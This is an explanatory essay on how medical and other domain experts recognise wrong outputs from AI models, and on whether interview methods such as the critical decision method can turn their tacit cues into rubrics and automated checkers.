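# How Domain Experts Recognize Wrong Model Outputs, and Whether That Knowledge Can Guide Oversight Tools

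## What experts notice and why it is hard to write down

People with long experience in a field can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Psychologists have studied this ability mostly in firefighters, nurses, pilots and others whose mistakes can do serious harm. It now also matters for checking AI models, which draft radiology reports, answer medical questions and do other work that used to need a specialist. If researchers could turn what specialists notice into written guidance, other people or other models might be able to check that work too. The models considered here include language models, weather models and clinical prediction tools, which estimate a patient's risk.

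The 2024 research paper that introduced Med-Gemini, Google's family of healthcare models, featured a brain scan on which the model had found something that radiologists missed, an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". To a layperson, this reads like any other line of a medical report. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. But the brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, and doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the neurologist Bryan Moore spotted the phrase and told the company. None of the paper's more than 50 authors or the medical professionals who reviewed it had caught the error. Google called it a misspelling and said that the model had found a real abnormality. Michael Pencina,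 chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought a hallucination (content that the model made up) much more likely.

Moore noticed a cue, which is a feature of a situation or an output that an expert uses, knowingly or not, to judge what is going on. This cue is among the easiest to write down, because a programmer could give a computer a list of brain structures and have it flag any name not on the list. Other errors leave no such cue in the text. Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University, showed a newer Google model, MedGemma, an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When the question included the patient's age and gender, the model diagnosed the problem correctly. When Gichoya asked only what the model saw in the X-ray, it described a normal adult chest. That description reads like a sound one, so only someone who looks at the image can tell that it is false.

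What experts notice is even harder to write down when a novice looks at the same thing and doesn't see the trouble. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed accounts of incidents from several occupations, none of them about AI errors. In one, an experienced nurse in a newborn intensive care unit was supervising a trainee when a baby caught her eye as she walked past. Its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. A heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding, and the chart showed that the baby's temperature had fallen over four readings. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee had also noticed the falling temperature, but had responded by turning up the heat in the incubator. A note to watch for a falling temperature would have given her no new information, because what she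 lacked was the ability to recognize the pattern of signs that meant the baby was sick and not just cold.

### Tacit knowledge and recognition

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who gave it its familiar wording in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills such as cycling, which people perform without being able to say how they keep their balance, and extends the point to recognition. We can pick a familiar face out of millions, yet almost any description of it would fit millions of other people.

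Polanyi's explanation was that when we recognise a face, we attend to the whole face and only rely on its features. If we attend to the features instead, we can name some of them, but we stop seeing the face as a whole, and each feature looks different in isolation. He thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the lists are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them to patients.

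Some tacit knowledge can still be put into words. Polanyi granted that studies of body movement can identify some of the parts of a skill, and that this may help in training. But he claimed that such an analysis is always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover how to put the parts together. An expert could also sincerely name the wrong cue, as subjects did in an experiment that Polanyi cites. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned.

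The recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues built from interviews with fire commanders, includes an account of how recognition can turn into doubt. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, asked 26 commanders about 156 points in past incidents at which they could have acted differently. The commanders seldom compared options. Instead, they matched the fire to a kind they knew. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, lists four things that come with such a match: plausible goals, the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen, and a typical course of action. If the commanders had time, they imagined the action first to see whether it would work. The expectations also serve as a check on the match. One commander took a basement fire in a four-storey apartment building for a laundry-chute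 fire that had only just started, because no smoke showed outside. He sent crews upstairs, expecting them to get above it, but they reported that they were too late. He walked back to the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, realised that the fire was engulfing the whole building, and switched from fighting it to evacuating people. On this model, experts sense that "something is off" when events violate their expectations.

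The evidence for the model consists largely of what commanders said afterwards, and Klein accepts that they may have compared options unconsciously or misreported what they did. The finding that commanders handled over 80% of decision points by recognition includes trivial decisions. When a later study counted only non-routine command decisions, the share was 58% for experts and 46% for novices. These percentages describe how people chose what to do. Checking a machine's output depends on a different part of the model, in which a violated expectation alerts an expert to an error, and the percentages do not measure how often that happens.

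In their paper on problem detection, Klein and colleagues retell an incident that comes closer to that task, though the machine was a simple one. A nurse tested a newborn's blood sugar with a test strip, and the reading came out between 45 and 90, where anything under 45 is critical. She doubted the reading because the baby was pale, sweating and shaking, and because it was large, and large babies tend to have low blood sugar. She repeated the test several times, distrusted every result, and finally asked someone from the laboratory to run a proper one. The true value was 25. She was right to trust her expectations over the strips, but if the strips had been accurate, the same persistence would have been a mistake. Klein and colleagues suggest that experts may be more prone than novices to this sort of fixation, because they are better at explaining away data that do not fit.

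### From an expert's doubt to a working tool

Elicitation is any procedure for getting an expert's knowledge into a form that others can use. For skilled work, the main family of procedures is cognitive task analysis (CTA), a set of interview and observation methods for describing the thinking behind a task. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide CTA into eliciting the knowledge, analysing it, and representing it in a form that people at work can use. They point out that an observer can see when someone makes a decision and what they do next, but not which cues or past experience they drew on. The critical decision method (CDM) is a CTA interview that goes over one real, non-routine incident several times with set questions about cues and choices. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do the task.

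The results could inform several kinds of oversight tools, which help people find a model's errors. Two are documents. An error schema is an organised list of error types that guides someone checking outputs, and a rubric is a list of separately checkable criteria for judging one answer or one kind of answer. A rubric for brain scan reports could include "Every anatomical structure in the report exists". The other three are programs. An AI judge is a model that scores or compares outputs, with or without a rubric. An AI auditor is a model that probes another model to find and report its failures. Automated failure search generates or selects inputs to find wrong outputs, and might, for instance, reword Gichoya's question a thousand times.

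Five things have to happen for a specialist's doubt to be useful in an oversight tool, and something can be lost at each of them.

1. The expert detects the error. The authors and reviewers of the Med-Gemini paper did not. People also relax around systems that are usually right. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, described to The Verge how a doctor whose shorthand a model expands into plain instructions will, after enough correct expansions, stop reading them. Airline pilots in simulated flights had a different difficulty, which Klein and colleagues describe. They had to accept or reject the recommendations of an automated system, and they often missed conflicts with safe operation because they could not anticipate what a recommendation would lead to.

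2. The expert reports the cue. Like the subjects in the shock experiment, the expert may name the wrong one, or may name too many. In the same volume as Klein's chapter, the engineer Jens Rasmussen summarises laboratory studies of physicians, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers in which experts picked out up to ten cues as relevant but usually used only two or three. Rasmussen warns against carrying this over to real work, since the experiments cut the judgement off from its normal context.

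3. Someone records it. Writing turns "this baby looks wrong" into "mottled skin", and Klein and colleagues note that this kind of abstraction often oversimplifies. A cue that consists of something missing is especially awkward to record. During the 1991 Gulf War a naval commander doubted a report of an incoming missile because no other ship had mentioned one. That silence means something only to a person who knows which ships should have seen the missile.

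4. A tool applies it. Polanyi observed that instructions depend on the pupil's own intelligence to supply what they leave out. A model that reads a rubric has to fill the same gap, and may fill it differently from the expert who wrote it. It also needs access to the right material: a judge that sees only text has no way to catch MedGemma's healthy chest.

5. The tool finds errors that it would otherwise have missed. If it was catching them already, the knowledge has survived the journey and added nothing. Success at this last step is transfer, a measured gain in another person's or a model's performance after it receives an expert's elicited knowledge.

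### Hits and false alarms

Measuring such a gain requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AI-written reports, 100 of them wrong, and a tool flags 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The tool's hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%.

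Neither number means much alone. If the tool also flagged a random half of the reports it had passed, it would catch 10 of the remaining 20 errors, raising its hit rate to 90%. But it would also flag 405 more correct reports, raising its false alarm rate to 55%. Giving an AI judge a list of experts' warning signs could similarly make it flag more outputs without making it any better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. A study that reports only the hit rate can't show whether the judge improved or just flagged more.

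The usefulness of the flags also depends on how common errors are. With hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *e* of outputs wrong, the share of flags that point to a real error is *he* / (*he* + *f*(1 − *e*)). In the hospital's case, before any random flagging, this is 80 flags out of 170, or 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were wrong, the same tool would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and a radiologist following them up would find an error about one time in thirteen. Frequent false alarms take up the radiologist's time, and Klein and colleagues point out that they also make it easy to dismiss the signs of a real problem.

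### Why the question matters now

In many places, specialists can no longer read every output, which would be the simplest remedy for wrong ones. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, writes that hundreds of millions of people ask AI health questions each week, and that nobody challenges the answers because nobody else sees them. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, adds that when such an answer does harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

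Some errors are found only because someone shows them to a specialist. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI summaries had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which sounds to most readers like ordinary healthy eating. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper had sent responses to charities and medical experts, and Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous for patients who need to be well enough for treatment. Google disputed the reporting and said many of the examples relied on incomplete screenshots.

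Inside hospitals, a clinician is at least supposed to read the output. But Shah told The Verge he does not trust people to review AI text at every level, and Gichoya said most radiologists could not work from AI drafts with so many hallucinations. Shah hopes one model will check another and warn the reader. Jonathan Chen, who directs medical education in AI at Stanford's medical school, answers that AI checking AI is still imperfect. They may disagree less than it seems, because how well the check works depends a good deal on the information the checking model has.

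No single kind of study covers the whole path from an expert's doubt to such a checker. Interviews about past incidents are good at bringing out cues that nobody had written down. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* recounts one study in which newborn-care nurses described signs of infection, some of them absent from the nursing literature of the time. But an interview cannot show that a cue drove the judgement, and much of this work predates language models. Tests that compare experts' accounts with what they and their colleagues do can show how much those accounts leave out. Researchers who watch specialists check real model outputs learn what the specialists look at and query, but may not know which outputs were wrong. Researchers who plant the errors themselves can measure hits and false alarms, because they know which outputs are wrong. An expert's cues can also be inferred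 statistically from a large number of decisions, although a feature that predicts a decision need not be the one the expert relied on. To measure how much experts' knowledge helps a tool, researchers have to run the same AI judge or failure search with and without the experts' criteria and compare the results.

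## Interviews about past incidents

The critical decision method grew out of the same interviews with fire commanders as the recognition-primed decision model. Klein's group asked the commanders about past emergencies because nobody can schedule an emergency and few people will think aloud during one. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, concentrate on non-routine incidents because most trained people can handle routine ones, so interviewers learn little from those about what an expert adds.

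### How the interview works

An interview typically lasts one to two and a half hours, most of it spent on a single incident. The interviewer goes over the incident several times, each time for a different purpose, and researchers divide up these passes in slightly different ways. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015) used four passes in interviews with ten infectious disease specialists about difficult cases.

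In the first pass, the expert chooses an incident and describes it from start to finish while the interviewer mostly listens. Klein and MacGregor look for incidents from the previous three months in which someone with less experience might have failed.

Next, the interviewer draws a timeline. The interviewer and the expert correct it together and mark the decision points, the moments when the expert could have acted differently. This exposes gaps and contradictions in the expert's first account. Klein and MacGregor believe it also revives memories, because the expert approaches the same events from another direction, as eyewitnesses do in some police interviews.

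In the third and most detailed pass, the interviewer asks a set of questions, or probes, at each decision point. The wording of the probes below comes from *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, a study of 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria.

| Subject | Probe | What the answer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | "What were you seeing, hearing or smelling" | Signs that the first account left out |
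| Past cases | "Were you reminded of any previous incident(s)" | The pattern that the expert matched |
| Goals | "What were your specific goals and objectives at each decision point?" | Moments when the expert's view of the situation changed |
| Options | "What other courses of action were considered or were available?" | Reasons for ruling something out |
| Key information | "What was the single most important information that you used" | Which cues carried the most weight |
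| Errors | "What mistakes are likely at each decision point?" | Misleading signs |
| Novices | "How might a novice have behaved differently?" | Knowledge that the expert takes for granted |

Interviewers also ask what the expert expected to happen next and what information they wished they had. Islam and colleagues asked the specialists about their gut feelings and how they knew things that had suddenly occurred to them.

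In the last pass, the interviewer asks what-if questions. Islam and colleagues asked one doctor what would have changed if the patient had caught a different pathogen. The answers help separate features that shaped a decision from those that were merely present. Klein and MacGregor found it especially useful to ask wildland firefighters what might have happened if they had not taken a particular action, because the answer revealed what the firefighters had been expecting.

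The researchers then use the transcripts to compile a critical cue inventory, which Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, describes as a collection of all the cues identified in the interviews. They may also write a situation assessment record, which ties the cues to particular moments. It starts with the expert's first reading of the situation and the accompanying goals, then lists each point where new information refined or overturned those goals.

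### An invented example: a wrong dose in a discharge summary

The interview in this example is invented, but the pharmacology is real. A hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, and a pharmacist checks the medicines before each patient goes home. One patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The draft says to continue apixaban, a drug that prevents clotting, at 5 mg twice a day. That dose is very common, but the standard treatment for a new clot is 10 mg twice a day for the first seven days and 5 mg twice a day after that. This patient started treatment on Tuesday evening and is leaving on Thursday, before the seven days are over.

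In her first account, the pharmacist says the dose looked too low for someone with a new clot, so she phoned the doctor, who corrected it. This gives the interviewer only one cue, and it adds little to her judgment that the dose was wrong.

When they draw the timeline, they find that she missed the error at first. She read past the apixaban in the list of medicines and went on to the paragraph about the hospital stay. There she saw that the patient's scan had been on Tuesday, and she went back to the list. So the second cue is the date of the diagnosis. Without the timeline, the interviewer would have recorded the dose as the only cue.

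The interviewer now asks what she was seeing when she turned back, and she says the list had only one line for apixaban. Asked what she had expected, she says two lines, one for each dose, or at least a date for the change. The missing date is the third cue. Asked about previous incidents, she recalls a doctor who once copied a dose from a template for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which patients usually take 5 mg from the start. The fourth cue is that the dose fits a different and more common use of the drug.

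When asked what information she used and how she got it, she says she opened the drug chart and saw that the nurses had given four doses of 10 mg. The fifth cue is that the draft told the patient to "continue" a dose he had never taken.

She thinks a novice would have looked up apixaban, found 5 mg twice a day among the normal doses, checked the patient's kidney function and stopped there. Her answer identifies a reassuring sign that a checker should not trust, rather than a new cue to look for.

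The interviewer finishes with two what-if questions. The pharmacist says that if the patient had started treatment ten days earlier, the same line would have been correct and the missing date would not have mattered. She thinks she would have let the dose through if the summary had left out the date of the scan.

| Cue | What brought it out | What it meant to the pharmacist | Where a checker would find it |
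|---|---|---|---|
| Dose looks low for a new clot | First account | Something is wrong | Summary |
| Diagnosis two days before discharge | Timeline | The first week of treatment is not over | Summary, outside the medicines list |
| No second dose or date for a change | Question about expectations | The higher starting dose has dropped out | Summary, as an omission |
| Dose fits a more common use of the drug | Question about past cases | The draft may have followed the wrong pattern | General knowledge of the drug |
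| "Continue" a dose the patient never took | Question about information | The draft contradicts the treatment given | Summary and drug chart |
| Dose is within the normal range | Question about novices | No reassurance | Drug reference |

Someone could turn the second and third rows into a rubric item: if a patient started apixaban for a new clot less than seven days before discharge, the summary gives the remaining days at 10 mg and the date of the change to 5 mg. An AI judge could apply this to the summary alone if the summary included the start date. It would also need the drug chart to notice the problem with "continue". An instruction based on the first account, to look out for doses that seem too low, would have given the judge very little guidance.

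### What the interviews have produced

The incidents in the following studies were mostly fires and illnesses, and none was an AI error. In a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, newborn-care nurses described signs of infection that were missing from the nursing literature. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, the 22 nurses had an average of 13 years' experience and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them. The researchers compiled the signs into a guide to early sepsis. They reported that CDM interviews drew out more than other interviews did, though the extra material may include signs that the nurses mentioned but did not use to detect infection.

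Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method to study necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of low-birth-weight babies that kills 20% to 40% of those who develop it. Nursing texts often listed its signs without separating early from late ones. Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals and divided their incidents into 117 stretches, starting a new one whenever the nurse's view of the baby changed. Increased girth came up in 29% of the stretches at the lowest level of concern, in 45% and 44% at the next two levels, and in 19% at the highest. This sign seems to start a nurse worrying and to matter less once the illness is obvious.

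Militello used these patterns to build a framework for early detection. One or two early bowel signs prompt an experienced nurse to look for more. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually lead the nurse to notify a doctor or the charge nurse. Any late sign, such as visible blood in the stool, calls for immediate attention. The framework is close to a set of rules that a program could follow, but one of its signs of infection is "look of the baby", the same kind of judgement that the interviews were supposed to break down. A program would need much more help to apply that sign.

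Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones, and suggested that two years may be long enough to learn how to assess the disease. Or the interviews may be better at bringing out what nurses in general know than what only the best of them notice.

The firefighter study produced a larger inventory. The researchers examined 134 decision points and found 41 cues, which they sorted into five types:

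- 11 safety cues, such as a cracked wall or the way smoke is behaving
- 14 cues to the nature of the problem, such as the colour of the smoke
- 7 environmental cues, such as wind direction
- 5 emotive cues, such as shouts for help from a crowd
- 4 cues about command, such as the number of fire engines at the scene, which can tell a senior officer to take over

The inventory leaves out much of what the officers said about these cues. One officer said that a crowd shouting for help was a great indication that something was going on. Another warned that crowds sometimes make a fire look more serious than it is by screaming at a little smoke. Both were talking about the same entry in the inventory, and a reader who has only the inventory cannot tell whose advice to follow. The researchers conclude that identifying cues is not especially hard for people with the right training, but that understanding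 what the cues imply is harder. They acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive.

Experts can assess the same cue in different ways. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital in which 14 doctors recalled 23 cases involving sepsis. One important cue was capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. The doctors assessed it in several ways, so the team drew up a separate inventory for it. The team then built the cues into simulated cases for training, and wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to make them feel cold. Experts' odds of recognising sepsis in the simulations were 2.6 times those of novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with no difference between the groups.

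The stories can be useful even without an inventory. Klein and MacGregor showed short accounts of data analysts' work to a sponsor who was considering an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from experts. Once the sponsor understood what the analysts did, the project ended.

*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of 80 studies published between 1993 and 2019, of which 30 were in surgery and only one was in pharmacy. The CDM was the most common method, with 36 studies. Of the 80 studies, 64 looked at routine or typical events, 13 at challenging ones and three at rare ones or anomalies. Since only 16 studies looked at anything out of the ordinary, at least 20 of the CDM studies must have looked at routine or typical events, which the method's designers wanted to avoid. A count of published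 studies therefore overstates how much evidence there is about experts' responses to unusual cases. The reviewers also did not assess the studies' risk of bias, so the count shows how popular the method is more than how accurate it is.

Researchers still use the method for similar purposes. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026) combined CDM interviews with a consensus exercise among sepsis leaders to plan training for nursing students. Others have used it in designing AI systems. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six defence intelligence analysts about memorable pieces of work to learn how AI could support them.

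Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that analysts learn what is normal in their field by reading many reports, which helps them notice what is unusual. They warn that if software extracted the facts and analysts stopped reading the reports, the analysts would be worse at spotting nuances and missing information. Something similar could happen to pharmacists who only ever checked a model's drafts, although the analysts were not describing AI errors and the interviews do not test this.

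### Whether the accounts are reliable

*Use of the Critical Decision Method to Elicit Expert Knowledge* (Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt, 1998) reviewed the evidence on the method's reliability. According to Militello's summary in the 2026 report, it cited research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after their first interview, and studies in which separate coders agreed on how to classify what the experts had said.

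Agreement between coders depends on what they are coding. In the study of bowel disease, two coders independently classified a sample of 24 stretches. Their kappa was 0.81 for cues but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither kind of reliability shows that an account is true. A person who has told a story many times will probably repeat it the same way whether or not it is right. Two coders can agree completely that a nurse mentioned a cue, even if that cue played no part in her judgement. Hoffman and colleagues' evidence on validity is a little more helpful because it comes from a separate group of nurses, who judged the findings from the newborn-care interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. But these nurses would presumably also have approved of any mistaken belief that was common in their profession.

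Klein and MacGregor defend experts' memories by arguing that these incidents are vivid. Sometimes lives were at stake, and the people involved have since thought about and discussed the events. In Klein and MacGregor's experience, memory for such incidents seems quite good even after a year or more. But thinking about and discussing an event can also make the remembered version neater than what happened. An expert who knows how the incident ended may remember the early signs as clearer than they were.

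The probes may add to this problem. An interviewer who keeps asking for reasons will usually get some, but can't be sure whether the expert remembered them or has just worked them out. Anyone who knew how doctors prescribe apixaban could have supplied most of the invented pharmacist's cues without having noticed any of them on the day. Experts also leave things out, and Swaby and colleagues cite a figure of up to 70% of a task's components and decision steps.

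Klein and MacGregor concede that the cues behind rapid recognition were particularly hard to elicit, as they are with virtually every method. Cues were easier to elicit when the expert had time to deliberate. The method is therefore likely to be least dependable for doubts that experts have before they can explain them. It should reveal more about why the pharmacist went to the drug chart, which she did deliberately, than about what made her stop at the date of the scan.

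### The errors that nobody caught

Careful interviewing can reduce problems with memory, but the choice of incidents is harder to fix. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 discharge summaries, that 20 contain a wrong dose, and that pharmacists catch eight of them. Only those eight can come up as incidents in an interview. The resulting inventory of cues may describe very well how pharmacists caught them, but the hospital has more need of cues to the other 12. The 980 summaries with correct doses will not come up either, so nobody will learn how many of them also lack a date or use the word "continue". The inventory therefore can't include a hit rate or a false alarm rate for its cues.

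The missing false alarm rate matters in Militello's study too. All the early signs of the bowel disease are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay in intensive care, and most babies who show them do not have it. The framework sensibly deals with this by requiring combinations of signs, but interviews about babies who had the disease cannot establish how often those combinations occur in babies without it.

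Experts choose which incidents to describe, which narrows the sample further. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that memorable events can bias this choice. They also say that part of the method's appeal is that people get to tell the stories "they are most proud of". The interviews therefore probably underrepresent mistakes, such as approving a wrong dose.

Researchers who use this method partly address the problem by asking about failures as well. Klein and MacGregor look for errors because errors are a good source of information about how people use their knowledge. Militello asked the nurses first for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which their hunch was wrong, and finally for one in which they had missed the early signs or attributed them to another problem. The second case can reveal cues that raise false alarms, and the third can reveal cues that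 people overlook. However, Militello's published results group the cues by the nurse's level of concern, not by whether the nurse was right, so readers can't see which signs separated correct hunches from wrong ones.

Asking about failures also works better in nursing than it would for many AI errors. A nurse who misses the early signs usually finds out, because the baby gets sicker. A pharmacist who misses a wrong dose in a discharge summary may never hear of the patient again, and if the patient returns with another clot, the doctors may not trace it to the summary. The pharmacist can only recall the missed error if someone later discovered it and told her.

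Militello replies more generally that measures of reliability and validity designed for experiments are difficult to apply to qualitative methods. That is fair if interviews are meant to suggest cues that researchers can test in some other way, but less persuasive if a hospital plans to put the inventory straight into a checking tool.

The interviewer can also avoid this problem by supplying the incident. In the 1990s Militello and Hutton developed a set of simpler techniques for people with little training in CTA, including the simulation interview. The expert works through a prepared scenario, which can be as basic as a page of text, and then answers questions about the cues they noticed and the mistakes a less experienced person might make. Militello and Hutton wanted to spare new interviewers the difficult job of drawing out a suitable story, but the format also means that the expert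 doesn't choose the incident. A researcher could use it to show pharmacists summaries that their colleagues had wrongly approved. But the pharmacists might look harder than usual, because they would know that someone had picked each summary for a reason.

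## Tests of how complete and how useful experts' accounts are

Researchers measure how much an expert leaves out by comparing the expert's account with a fuller description of the same task. Most of these comparisons come from surgery, where experts teach by talking as they operate and a camera can record what they say. Richard Clark, Maura Sullivan, David Feldon and their colleagues carried out many of these comparisons, none of which concerned AI errors.

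### What experts leave out

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to doctors early in their training. The researchers had told the surgeons to think out loud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, and then an interviewer went over the film and asked about the thinking behind it. From these interviews the team drew up one checklist of 26 steps, such as getting the scope past a bend in the colon, and another of decisions, such as how hard to push without causing harm. They then compared the transcript of each lesson with the checklists and counted an omission for each item the surgeon had not described.

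The three surgeons mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps. When the team gave credit only for explaining how to do a step, the scores fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. The scores for decisions were 43%, 25% and 38%. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers and knew they were on camera.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) repeated the exercise with the cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught it on film, and three more gave interviews for the master list, so the list did not depend only on the surgeons being tested. Its 46 items comprised 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions. On average, the teachers left out 60% of the list, including 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

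The "up to 70%" that Swaby and colleagues quote in their review goes back to this study. It fits the two categories with the most omissions but overstates the average for the task. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar figure. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt (a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery) into the main artery of the thigh. Four spoke from memory alone, five had instruments and visual aids, and one had a CTA interview. The four who spoke from memory alone omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The paper also describes the CTA account as about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but this is a separate result and depends on a single surgeon's interview.

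Later work cites the figure with little of its original context. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state simply that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Jury (2015), in *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction*, provides some support from outside surgery. Jury interviewed English teachers about how they teach essay writing and considered the results consistent with omissions of up to 70%. Still, the figure is best read as the share of decisions that a few surgeons left out when describing a few procedures. These studies did not count the cues that alert an expert to an error, and experts could omit a higher or lower share of those.

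The omissions counted in these studies are things experts left unsaid, which may be quite different from things they are unable to say. The checklists came from interviews, so every item on them is something that at least one surgeon put into words when asked. Knowledge that no surgeon could state was not on the lists, so it could not be counted as missing. The invented pharmacist's first account of the apixaban error contained one of the six entries in her final table. By the same method, that account would have an omission rate of 83%, yet she supplied the other five entries within a couple of hours.

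Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation, meaning that with years of practice experts come to perform a skill without conscious attention and lose access to its steps. This explanation is plausible for some items, but the colonoscopy checklist also includes obtaining the patient's consent, which surgeons are unlikely to do unconsciously. Another item is the choice between two kinds of snare for removing a growth, which a surgeon has little reason to mention if the patient has no growths. Sullivan and colleagues accept that the surgeons might have said more if the case had been more difficult. They also had only one analyst, so they could not check whether a second would have scored the transcripts the same way.

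### How much questions and extra experts recover

Prompting experts recovers some of what they leave out. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 items (44%) when talking freely at the start of the CTA interview, and 31 (66%) once the interviewer began to ask questions. A third of the list was still missing.

The usual way to fill in what one expert omits is to interview more experts. Jury combined three teachers' accounts, had a fourth check the result, and concluded that three or four experts can make up for what each one omits. Sullivan and colleagues cite research in other fields that puts the number between two and five. A simple calculation shows why a few might be enough. If each expert independently mentions any given item with probability *p*, then *n* experts together mention a share 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of the items. If each expert omits 70%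 of the items (*p* = 0.3), three experts would cover 66% of the list, four 76% and six 88%.

Pooling experts' accounts works well if the experts forget different things. But if one surgeon leaves out a step because practice has made it automatic, it has probably become automatic for the others too, so a sixth surgeon will skip it as well. The evidence for pooling is also partly circular. The master list consists of what the experts said, so combining all their accounts recovers the whole list by definition, however much they all left out.

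Capturing expertise is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise, and their own analysis took about 30. Even so, it seems fairly safe for someone writing a rubric to assume that one specialist's unprompted list of warning signs will probably omit a good deal that the same specialist could add if asked, and that two or three colleagues are likely to add more.

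### Whether experts report the right cause

A complete account can still be wrong about what drove the judgement. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

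Another experiment they discuss, by the psychologist Norman Maier, is closer to the expert's situation because the hidden influence was useful. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swayed. Many then found this solution in under a minute, but most did not mention the swaying cord when they explained how they got the idea.

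Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for the cause of a judgement infer a plausible one, much as an outsider would, rather than finding the real one by introspection. Their answer is correct whenever the plausible cause happens to be the real one, so the theory does not imply that experts are usually wrong about their cues, only that their sincerity is no evidence that they are right. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that a reanalysis of one related experiment showed people did have some access to them.

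Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), tried to specify when such reports can be trusted. On their account, people can report what they are attending to at the moment, and thinking aloud does not change their thinking much as long as the researcher asks only for those thoughts. Reports go wrong when a researcher asks about something the person never directly attended to, because the person then has to infer the answer instead of remembering it. This explains the stockings result, since no shopper was thinking about position and a question about its influence could only produce a guess.

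The two sides therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. Both would distrust explanations constructed afterwards, and they differ mainly over how much is left once those are set aside. Delay also affects what people report. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision produced more material than people who spoke afterwards, and gave more insight into the steps along the way. But the extra material is not necessarily more accurate. Thinking aloud also cannot bring out a cue that never enters the expert's attention, so someone in Maier's experiment could have talked throughout and still not mentioned the cord.

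Suppose a doctor is checking an AI-written summary that gives a patient's blood glucose as 5.5 mg/dL. 5.5 is normal in mmol/L, the other common unit, but in mg/dL it would be a medical emergency. The doctor says, "I noticed the unit was odd." If she says this as she reads the line, she is reporting what has her attention, and Ericsson and Simon's conditions give good reason to believe her.

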